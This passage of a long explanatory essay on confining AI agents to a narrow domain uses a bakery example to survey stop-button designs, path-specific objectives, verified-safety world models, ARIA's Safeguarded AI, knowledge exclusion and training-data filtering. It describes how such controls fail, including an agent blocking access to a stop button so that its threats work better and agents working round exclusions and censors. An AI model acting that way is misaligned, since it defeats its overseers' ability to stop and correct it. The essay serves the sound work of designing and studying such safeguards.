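$W_0$ is the default course of the mills. No path runs from the decision to $W_0$, so the agent has no control incentive over the mills. The obvious default for a stop button is that nothing happens when someone presses it, but the default for the mills has to be forecast, which brings all the problems of a frozen forecast.

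In Holtman's account, only the agent in the planning world has the goal, and the real system just carries out that agent's choices. This is Holtman's answer to the objection that a clever enough agent would notice that the stop button stands in the way of its goal and disable it. The answer is sound for a program that computes its actions this way, but less reassuring for a neural network trained to imitate such a program, since the network may have learned a different goal.

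Planning for a world that differs from the real one also has practical drawbacks. An agent whose plans ignore the stop button won't prepare for being stopped, so nobody may be there to take the loaves out of the oven. Holtman suggests a more advanced design could switch to a prepared shutdown routine.

Cutting one path can also leave others open. In Holtman's example, an agent that makes paperclips considers threatening people to get their help. Pressing the stop button does nothing in the planning world, but blocking access to it first changes how people behave and makes the threats work better. In the bakery example, if a designer freezes the mills but forgets the bakery next door, the agent may arrange to take over the neighbour's flour. Holtman adds that mistakes in learning and random exploratory actions can still cause harm. He doesn't think any technique can provably reduce the risk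 to zero, so he recommends several independent safeguards.

### Objectives that ignore gains through protected variables

A designer can get much the same result by changing how the agent scores its plans. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the environment into ordinary variables and "delicate" ones. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say what outcome we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. The paper's examples include a person's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, since deliberately influencing a price may count as market manipulation.

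The agent then ranks each action $a$ by

$$E\left[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right]$$

This is the expected score if the agent takes action $a$ while the delicate variables $Z$ have the values they would have had under a default action $\bar a$. This effectively turns the earlier test of whether a plan uses the mills as a means into the score. If the mills are delicate and the default is the shop's usual order, plan B gets no credit for changing them and scores the same as plan A.

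In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. That makes the short way worth 0 points, so the agent takes the long way.

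The agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, and its average score rose to 1.43. If the owner has already booked flour from far away, the bakery agent can use it. Designers often want this, but it also means the agent treats an accident it has just caused as its new starting point.

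Everything depends on the default. Farquhar and colleagues describe three kinds, which would look like this in the bakery.

| Default | In the bakery | What the designer needs | A likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted policy | The mills as they would be if the shop placed only its usual orders | A simulation of the mills and their customers | An unusually busy week in the shop |
| A natural course | A seasonal forecast of the mill's stock | Records of how the stock normally moves | Records from weeks when the agent had booked extra flour |
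| A fixed state | The mill's stock stays as it is today | One current reading | A strike or a poor harvest |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice. It can correct the error in the bakery's frozen forecast, because an accurate simulation of the usual orders would include the strain they put on the mill. Both plans would then score 0.86, and the agent would still choose plan A. But if the agent bakes 1,000 loaves in a holiday week and needs twice the flour, the default will again understate the strain.

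The fixed state requires the least work of the three. For example, Everitt and colleagues' recommender system uses the user's original preferences. In all three cases, the default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering, so it cannot be updated with the mill's confirmation email.

No experiment can fully measure a path-specific score when a plan has more than one step. The owner can observe the loaves produced under plan B, or the state of the mills without plan B, but not the loaves that plan B would have produced with the mills left as they were. The agent needs a simulation or further assumptions to work that out. Someone also has to draw the causal diagram and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing the delicate variables a complicated ethical decision.

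### Accidental effects on the variables left out

A system can still influence a variable after losing its incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by simulating an article recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever the service showed them. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate and tried all three defaults. Each one slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences kept drifting, even under completely random recommendations, which serve no goal.

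The method is therefore safe only for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. A large flour market may be stable in this sense, but a village mill with four customers probably isn't, because one careless order can empty it.

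In the bakery, the frozen forecast can make such accidents worse. If the mill's condition never changes in the planning model, the mill never runs out of flour, so an order for 40 tonnes looks as likely to arrive as one for 400 kg. The agent also has a local reason to order a lot, because spare flour in the storeroom protects the shop against a missed delivery. Ordering a lot would still work if the mills stayed as they were, so neither the altered planning world nor the path-specific score removes its advantage.

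A sensible baker might keep a reserve of one or two weeks anyway. But in the planning model, only the price of flour and the size of the storeroom discourage a larger one. The other bakeries' shortage would be a side effect that the model leaves out, along with the bakeries themselves. The weekly cap on flour orders would prevent the worst of this without a detailed model of the market.

Some accidental effects are also systematic. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who happens to find the most radicalising articles the most interesting. A recommender that aims only to show interesting articles will radicalise this user as reliably as one that aims to radicalise. They leave such cases to future research.

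### Proofs about a model

A designer can't use a frozen planning model to tell whether a plan harms anyone outside the domain, so they may want to check the plan with a different model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The approach has three parts.

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world.
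- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of harm, that anyone with the right tools can check.

For the bakery, the specification might require that the agent's orders leave another bakery without flour in at most 1% of weeks. If $M$ is the world model and $\pi$ the agent's policy, the verifier has to show that

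$$P_M(\text{another bakery runs out because of the agent} \mid \pi) \leq 0.01$$

The subscript matters because the guarantee holds only relative to $M$. In a model where the mills never respond to the agent, the probability is zero for every policy, even one that buys all the flour in the county, so the proof would be valid but worthless.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. Where possible, it should be cautious and allow for more than will actually happen. A model for checking safety has to include the outside effects that a planning model leaves out to restrict the agent. A designer could use both, with a narrow model for choosing the plan and a wide one for approving it. Harms's example of the car designer and the separate checker illustrates how both parts of such a system can miss the same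 danger.

The wide model can contain a range for the probability of a failed delivery, say from 0.05 to 0.15, instead of a single value. The verifier then uses the worst value and guarantees a success rate of at least $0.85 \times 0.98 \approx 0.83$ for plan A. The true rate of 0.86 satisfies this guarantee, although it was below the single prediction of 0.90. A wider range is safer but gives a weaker guarantee, and if it is wide enough, the verifier will reject every useful plan.

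Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide the same assurance as a proof, partly because the world may change in response to the system. A driverless car might cover a million miles without trouble, then become less safe as human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof has the same weakness if it relies on a model in which human drivers never change, but that assumption is written down, so people can challenge it.

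### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest effort to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. It has been under way since mid-2024, and its first director was David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams across the UK were working on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

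The plan has since changed considerably. In an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why it had cancelled a phase meant to develop specialised machine learning (ARIA, 2025). He expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the same abilities soon, so a dedicated team no longer seemed worth the money. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that phase to tools for writing and checking mathematical models, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead, and it will end in late 2027.

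ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards applications in cybersecurity. Its web page lists eight new projects, with £22 million of funding, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to contain AI agents. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, though the first-round teams can finish their work.

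Software is a sensible place to start because a program's code specifies exactly what the program should do at each step. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which software with proven properties withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Nobody has an equally exact description of a flour market. The project closest to the bakery example is SAILS, which studies supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA, its team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet show that a proof about such a model would hold for the real supply chain.

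Ammann's thesis acknowledges that guarantees are relative to a formal model, and one of its remedies is a monitor that raises an alarm when new observations don't fit the model. This would work well for the bakery if the mill closed, since the next two deliveries would both fail. A small error in the model is much harder to detect. To distinguish a rate of 12 failed deliveries per 100 weeks from a rate of 8, the shop would need about six years of weekly records, even if it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the change. Monitoring the mill's stock directly would be quicker, but would require a model of the mill.

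## Limits on what the system knows

The agent still knows about the mills after a designer freezes them in the planning model. The designer can go further and try to keep the agent from ever learning that distant mills take reservations, so that it doesn't consider plan B. This is difficult because the agent has to know about flour deliveries to do its job, and the deliveries come from mills.

### The basement and the number 333

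Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, described this kind of limit in general terms. An epistemic exclusion keeps an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to a kind of model that can't be as accurate as possible. If the AI can rewrite itself, it must also not want to model the excluded part, because otherwise it could remove the limit. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that such an AI would keep, and he used two examples to show why it would be hard.

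One example of such a limit is an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in your basement. If there is a freezer down there, the AI needs something in its model that switches on and off with the freezer to predict the electricity meter. The model may have no entry for "freezer", only one for unexplained electricity use that comes and goes in cycles and grows in hot weather. Yudkowsky expects many simple solutions to produce something like this, which isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role.

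The formula for an accurate prediction shows why. If $b$ stands for the possible contents of the basement,

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_b P(\text{future} \mid b, \text{past})\,P(b \mid \text{past})$$

Suppose two histories support different beliefs about the basement, and those beliefs lead to different predictions for the meter. An AI that predicts the meter accurately has to treat the two histories differently, so its internal state carries information about the basement.

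Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. It isn't, because $333 = 3 \times 111$, but deleting one line from a table wouldn't hide this. The digits add up to 9, so anyone who knows the rule of "casting out nines" can see that 9 divides the number. Yudkowsky also asks what the AI would do if someone told it to multiply 3 by $(100 + 10 + 1)$. Counting primes also reveals the answer, since there are 67 up to 332 and still 67 up to 334. The designer would have to damage the AI's multiplication, digit rule and counting wherever they bear on 333, and the AI would then no longer be a very good mathematician.

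Most facts are linked to many others, so an AI that predicts the rest of the world accurately tends to reconstruct whatever is missing. Yudkowsky himself replies that a practical exclusion doesn't have to be perfect, because its purpose may allow the AI to know a little about the excluded subject and be slightly inaccurate about everything else.

How inaccurate the AI's model becomes depends on which subject is left out. For instance, a designer might want an AI not to model distant alien civilisations. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* points out that there are no visible aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the model. Flour mills are harder to leave out, because every sack in the storeroom came from one.

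### What the invoices reveal

Suppose the designer deletes every mention of mills from the bakery agent's training and records. The agent still receives invoices for flour, because it has to plan around the supply. Each invoice shows the order date, delivery date, price and any surcharge.

A quarter of the deliveries really come from a distant mill and the rest from a mill nearby. Deliveries from the distant mill take four days 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the nearby one. A fuel surcharge appears on 80% of the distant mill's invoices and 5% of the nearby mill's. If the two signs are otherwise independent, a four-day delivery with a surcharge gives odds of

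$$\frac{P(\text{distant} \mid \text{invoice})}{P(\text{nearby} \mid \text{invoice})} = \frac{0.25}{0.75} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} = 48$$

which is a probability of about 98%. Nobody has to give the agent these percentages. With enough invoices, it can find that deliveries fall into two groups, because that makes its predictions more accurate. A delivery time is also a rough measure of distance, so an agent that schedules shops in three different towns could estimate where the slow deliveries start from.

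The agent may then notice that slow deliveries always arrive in time if it orders a week earlier than necessary. Ordering early works because the distant mill sets flour aside, so it is a small version of plan B. The agent has found this method without any concept of a mill and without learning that other bakeries may go short.

The exclusion still prevents the agent from booking flour from six mills that have never supplied the shop, because the invoices contain no information about such mills. That may be good enough, in Yudkowsky's sense, if it was the owner's reason for the exclusion, but not if she wanted to protect the other customers of the mills she already uses.

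### Approving subjects one at a time

An allowlist can limit what a system models as well as what it does. The "behaviorist genie" is allowed to model minds only with an approved class of models. A system that can't model its programmers well is less able to manipulate them, and one that can't simulate people in detail can't accidentally create and mistreat a simulated person. The genie could still be extremely good with materials and machines, which is why Arbital counts it among the few restricted designs that might be both safer to build and able to do something important.

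One of the two broad ways to build it is a cleanly designed system that would detect when a modelling problem is about to involve minds and pass it to a special set of permitted models. The designer needs a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, even when it is modelling something that humans only partly affect. In the bakery, that includes almost everything, since people grow the wheat, drive the lorries and buy the bread.

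The alternative is a system that can't improve itself and runs on algorithms its designers know. Human monitors identify each new subject and decide whether to approve it. As long as the system can't get around the list of approved subjects, it won't study "how to influence the owner" unless the monitors approve it. Arbital warns that this takes a lot of vigilance. The system might try to open a new subject involving humans every second, and monitors checking each one by hand would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

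Subjects are also harder to check than actions. A tool call names the tool, so ordinary code can compare it with a list, but a pattern inside a neural network has no label. If the owner approves "ovens", "dough" and "deliveries", the system can still include information about the mills under "deliveries".

A commenter on Arbital's entry thought the idea too unlikely to matter soon, because people would have to accept a massive loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that stays under control until it starts thinking about people, since such a fault would suggest a deep problem that would cause trouble anyway. This second objection is a good reason not to rely on the exclusion alone, but it doesn't show that the exclusion is useless.

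Harms objects that a system like this probably couldn't accept correction properly. To do so, it would have to tell its owner apart from the rest of the world. It would also have to distinguish "when I say 'shut down', turn off" from "shut down", which takes some idea of what the owner means.

### Erasing information and capping it

A designer could train forbidden subjects out of a network instead of approving subjects. *Censoring out-of-domain representations* describes one way to do this, an idea from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. The designer adds a second network, the adversary, which is trained to read forbidden information from the first network's internal activity. When the adversary succeeds, training changes the first network to make that information harder to read.

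Erasing everything about the outside could make the system useless, so the proposal lets it keep as much as some simple model that is known to be safe. One way to write this is

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{base}} - \min_{\phi} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the settings of the main network and the adversary, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error, $L_{\text{base}}$ is the error of the simple safe model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the bakery, the adversary might try to predict the distant mill's stock, while the safe model knows only that deliveries fail in 8 weeks out of 100. The agent pays a penalty only if its internal activity reveals more than that.

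Commenters quickly pointed out that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain. If it only checks for knowledge of the mill's stock, the agent can still learn which carriers have free lorries, and training will find the best solution that this adversary doesn't detect. One commenter added that the penalty only makes outside knowledge less attractive to a very capable system. An agent doing engineering in a sealed box would have a strong reason to learn about what is just outside the box, and might accept the penalty.

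Another commenter suggested reversing the method by erasing everything except knowledge of the permitted domain. This resembles an allowlist and should be more reliable, but the designer has to define the domain through examples, which can easily imply one that is too wide or too narrow. The commenter proposed a small test in which a system is trained to translate between languages A and B and between B and C, to see whether the method can stop it from translating between A and C.

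Censoring what a network takes from its data doesn't limit what a system can work out by thinking. A related proposal has an overseer check every computation the agent wants to run. Let $F$ be the forbidden subject, $K$ the results the agent already has, and $H$ the overseer's uncertainty in bits. The overseer releases a new result $x$ only if

$$H(F \mid K) - H(F \mid K, x) \leq \varepsilon$$

Suppose the overseer considers it equally likely that the distant mill will or won't sell out this week, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If a calculation would raise the probability of one outcome to 90%, the uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits, and a cap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would block the result.

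The proposal's author went on to list so many problems that it became mostly an exercise in finding flaws. A refusal itself tells the agent that the calculation had something to do with the mill. An overseer that already knows whether the mill will sell out approves everything, because it has no uncertainty left to reduce. General methods can also exceed the cap. A faster way to solve equations might help with the oven schedule, but it would also help the agent make predictions about the mill.

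The most basic problem is that useful answers carry information about whatever makes them useful. A plan that reliably gets flour to the shop by Thursday reveals something about when the mill can deliver. If the forbidden subject is the owner's mind, any plan she would like reveals something about her. An agent can also badly affect something it barely understands, as the order for 40 tonnes of flour showed.

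### Specialists with metered knowledge

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed starting with a system that knows almost nothing, then controlling everything it learns. He was writing about a future in which AI systems can build better AI systems but nobody understands what is inside them.

1. An existing AI builds the smallest system it can that is still able to learn a wide range of subjects. (MDL stands for "minimum description length".)
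2. People teach copies of this small learner from selected material and keep a record of what each copy has received. Drexler calls this knowledge metering.
3. Each copy becomes a specialist in one subject. A second round of shrinking can remove knowledge it doesn't need, and even its ability to learn.
4. A specialist starts every task from the same saved state, so it doesn't build up knowledge about the world from the tasks people give it.
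5. Several specialists work together on problems too broad for any one of them.

The shrinking step should remove facts because they take up space and are easy to teach later. Drexler compares the small learner to an infant, which can learn any language but starts out knowing no words. No amount of intelligence will produce a Chinese dictionary from general principles, because the vocabulary depends on accidents of history. The phone number of a distant mill is the same kind of fact. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so an agent that has never seen the mill's number won't work it out.

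A system can infer other facts from what it does know. Drexler acknowledges that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world. The bakery's invoices are such a sample. Restarting the agent from a saved state after each invoice would help, because it could not find patterns across a hundred invoices, but it would also forget that deliveries are slow in January.

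Drexler applies the scheme to engineering. One specialist discusses requirements with the user, another turns them into a formal description, and others generate designs, test them in simulation and keep a catalogue of good ones. The designers never deal with the user directly. He warns that a system built from safe parts can still be dangerous, and that planning a circuit and planning a strategy lie on a continuum.

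Harms's example of the car designer and the separate safety checker shows one way this can happen. Harms argues that a single system doing both jobs would detect the danger that both of them miss. For a milder version, suppose the bakery has a program that orders flour using only the shop's own records. It has learned that ticking a box marked "priority" makes the flour arrive on time, so it ticks the box every week. A checker has information about the mill and its customers but receives only an ordinary order for 500 kg. The ordering program has no data showing that priority orders delay other bakeries, while the checker can't see that the storeroom is already full.

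The owner can fix this by letting the checker see the storeroom, but only if she knows which fact is missing. Yudkowsky's version of the separation partly addresses this, since he would let the checker think more widely than the planner. The checker's only influence on the plan would be to answer yes or no. Still, the more of the planner's reasoning the checker needs to see, the closer the two come to being the joint system that Harms describes.

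### Filtering a language model's training data

Proposals from 2015 were largely theoretical, but researchers can now withhold a subject from a language model's training data and measure what the model fails to learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, then tested them with harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

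The filter first looked for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The researchers could then discard the rest or send them to a second model that judged whether the text really dealt with the unwanted subject. The strictest version discarded 8.4% of the documents in that set. Running the second model took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

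When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer on its own, they did no better than chance on the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They also tried training on deliberately false biology to suppress the knowledge further, but this often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

Discarding a whole document from the training data also discards its harmless parts. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to withhold medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier identified the medical tokens using the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The most effective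 version replaced each medical token with a neutral marker.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse than ordinary models in biology and showed no loss in more distant subjects. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models.

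The filtered models could still learn to decline medical questions. After the same training, the version with neutral markers declined them twice as often as an ordinary model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate what they have seen from what they haven't. This partly answers Wentworth's worry that a system that can't reason about the world outside its domain can't tell when it is leaving that domain, since a model may recognise that a subject is unfamiliar without knowing its content. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they wouldn't be much help in judging what harm an action outside their domain might do.

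Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. Removing more text can compensate, but the model then loses more of its other abilities. Topic labels also miss some of the text that teaches a skill. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

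Historical language models show how labels fail in practice. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and asked it about later events. They also tested several other historical models. Under the looser of two marking standards, no model gave acceptable answers on more than 0.9% of the events after its own cutoff. For most of the models, this is weak evidence of a clean boundary, because they also gave acceptable answers on few earlier events. The evidence is stronger for Talkie-1930, which gave acceptable answers on 53.3% of earlier events and 0.9% of later ones.

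Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records. The records dated some volumes by the year their series began, so later volumes passed the filter. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a similar case. The developer of a model trained on Chinese texts from before 1424 found eighteenth-century editing in 19% of the documents. The bakery's designer would have a similar problem if a folder marked "recipes" contained a letter from a miller.

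*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that relies less on perfect labels. It directs what a model learns from biology articles into a designated group of parameters, which the developer can then remove. Unlabelled biology articles mostly changed the same parameters, so removing those parameters could also remove what the model learned from articles that a filter would miss. In a test on Wikipedia, the method gave a better balance between losing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than two filters did. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

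Other methods, known as unlearning, are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of these methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted text and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. The two did about equally well overall. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the models judged each answer separately. Removed knowledge can return, although both O'Brien's team and Rathi and Radford found filtering more durable than unlearning.

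Developers currently filter training data mostly for simpler reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

All these experiments measure what a model can answer, not what it plans. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Plan B depends on both. A filter could remove the names of mills and the customs of the flour trade, but the idea of booking in advance also appears in texts about hotels, trains and restaurants.

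### Facts a model can work out or look up

A filter may remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* with leading models of the time. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between these cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training example named or described the hidden city. Afterwards, the model gave the city's correct name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning, and could often pick a typical local food.

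In another task, models trained on single coin tosses could give some indication of whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 tosses to establish with 90% confidence. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often state the rule that connected them. GPT-3.5 mostly did worse with up to 200 of the examples in a prompt than after training on thousands of them, so it probably inferred the facts during training.

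The results were unreliable, especially for complicated rules, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models of that time could infer anything dangerous this way. That offers little reassurance about today's far more capable models, since GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which models could say what behaviour they were being trained to show without being told.

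A designer who wants an ignorant agent therefore has to decide what it should lack.

| What the agent lacks | In the bakery | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The phone number of a distant mill | An invoice or an email |
| The ability to work a fact out | Seeing from delivery times that there is a second mill | More records, or a more capable model |
| The means to look a fact up | Access to the web | Anyone who answers the agent's questions |

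Filtering mainly deals with the first row. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking for questions that experts could answer from memory but that other people could answer easily only after reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the information even when they were given it. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a withheld skill from a few examples that a search tool finds. A bakery agent trained without any mention of mills could still find a list of them through a web search when it runs short of flour.

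Telling an agent not to use a piece of information is a much weaker safeguard than withholding it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word and asked each to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but another model, choosing between two possibilities, could identify it up to 79% of the time from the story's subject, setting and imagery. When the instructions to hide the word were stronger, the models writing the stories avoided its subject so carefully that the avoidance revealed the word.

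Role-playing models have a similar problem. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models on scenes that contained information a character couldn't know, such as speech out of earshot or a private message. Even when this information was marked as inaccessible, it affected the models' answers by 74.7 percentage points for unheard speech and 35.6 for speech in a language the character didn't understand, on the study's measure. Similarly, a bakery agent that has read the mills' phone numbers may still use them after being told to ignore them.

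Filtered models can use information they receive later, which can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let its model consult it only for trusted users. The bakery's owner could likewise keep her list of distant suppliers in a file that the agent can't open, and send the agent one name if the usual mill burns down.

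## Drawing a boundary in a connected world

Before a designer can limit the bakery agent's actions, objective, planning model or knowledge, someone has to decide what lies inside the agent's domain. Even for a small shop, there are at least five ways to draw that boundary, and each includes something that should be excluded and omits something the agent needs.

### Five meanings of "inside"

The simplest boundary is a region of space, such as everything within the shop's walls. A rule that the agent may act only inside those walls would permit plan B, because the agent sends its emails from a computer in the back room. The same rule would stop it from scheduling the delivery van. Restricting where the agent's effects end up doesn't help either, since every warm oven sends heat up the chimney into the street.

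A list of objects can include the ovens, the mixers, the storeroom and the van, wherever the van goes. But the list doesn't limit how the agent uses them. If the mill serves whoever comes first, the agent could send the van before dawn every day to collect the flour that other bakeries were coming for. The agent also couldn't use a replacement mixer until someone added it to the list.

A designer could instead use a causal diagram, and count a variable as inside only if an arrow runs straight from it to the loaves. But the same bakery can be drawn in more or less detail, and the level of detail affects which variables have direct arrows. The mills affect the loaves only through the shop's stock, so they count as outside if the diagram includes the stock. If someone leaves the stock out, an arrow runs straight from the mills to the loaves, and the mills count as inside. Similarly, if someone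 adds the oven's heat between the oven timer and the loaves, the timer loses its direct arrow and counts as outside.

If an AI's domain were defined by subject matter, such as "baking", the AI could not move the flour when the roof leaks or call a doctor for a baker with a burnt hand. But it could try to persuade every other bakery in town to close on Fridays, because that plan is entirely about baking.

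The last candidate is legal authority, meaning whatever the owner has the right to decide. This is practical because deeds, contracts and licences already record much of it, and courts settle disputes. But this boundary would allow plan B, because the owner may legally buy any flour that someone will sell her. And if the landlord owns the boiler, the agent couldn't turn it up on a cold night to help the dough rise, even if the landlord wouldn't mind.

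An agent that had to pass all five tests couldn't carry out plan B, because the mills aren't on the list of objects. It also couldn't touch the van, the new mixer, the oven timer, the roof or the boiler. If the agent can easily ask for permission, a boundary that is too narrow is usually better than one that is too wide, because the owner only has to answer an extra question when something is wrongly excluded, whereas wrongly allowing something may leave other people without flour.

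### What a pencil depends on

A designer who gives up on finding the right boundary might forbid all contact with the outside. *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958), an essay narrated by an ordinary wooden pencil, shows how much that would rule out. The pencil's parts include cedar, lacquer, graphite, pumice, wax and glue (Mises Wiki, *I, Pencil*). The people who help make it include the factory sweeper and the lighthouse keeper who guides a shipment into port.

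If the bakery agent asks someone to tick off the loaves with a pencil, its plan already relies on that lighthouse keeper. A rule against relying on anything outside the bakery would forbid using the pencil, flour or electricity, and so would rule out nearly all of the agent's work. A rule against changing anything outside would be almost as strict, because the bakery will eventually have to buy another pencil, and that purchase changes something outside.

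Read's example was meant to support free markets, but it also suggests a way to restrict an agent. Someone who buys a pencil doesn't have to plan how the graphite is shipped. The buyer pays the shop, the shop reorders, and each supplier up the chain fills its own customers' orders. An agent can therefore depend on a worldwide supply chain without planning across it. In Plan B, by contrast, the agent chooses its actions for their effect on the mills. A designer can let an agent rely on the supply chain and still forbid it from trying to steer the chain, provided that ordinary purchases do little harm by themselves.

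### How far a small change travels

It's natural to expect small troubles to cancel out across a large economy, since one firm's bad week coincides with another's good one. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out when they don't. In their model, $n$ sectors buy inputs from one another, and each sector's productivity suffers independent shocks. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the shock to sector $i$, and let $v_i$ be its influence, which takes in its customers, their customers and so on. The influences add up to 1. If every shock has standard deviation $\sigma$, the change $y$ in total output (in logarithms) is

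$$y = \sum_i v_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(y) = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

With 10,000 equally influential sectors, $\mathrm{sd}(y)$ is $\sigma/100$, so typical shocks of 10% to each sector move the whole economy by only about 0.1%. If one sector instead has a fifth of the influence and the others share the rest, the same shocks move the economy by about 2%, and splitting the small sectors into smaller ones would hardly reduce that.

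The theorem puts this in terms of who supplies whom. Let $d_i$ be sector $i$'s total share in the inputs of all sectors, and let $\mathrm{CV}$ be the standard deviation of these numbers divided by their average. For large $n$,

$$\mathrm{sd}(y) \;\geq\; c\,\frac{1+\mathrm{CV}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on $n$. If all sectors are equally important suppliers, $\mathrm{CV}$ is 0 and the bound shrinks as the economy grows. If one sector supplies everybody, $\mathrm{CV}$ is roughly $\sqrt{n}$ and the bound doesn't shrink at all. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that small shocks add up to large fluctuations only when sectors play very unequal roles as suppliers. How sparse the network of links is has no bearing on it. Indirect links do, because a sector with few customers can still set off a cascade if those customers supply everyone else.

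This suggests that the bakery's flour order matters more when it goes to a mill that supplies the whole county than when it goes to one of fifty similar mills. But the theorem is about total output, which doesn't visibly change when a neighbouring bakery has to close for a day.

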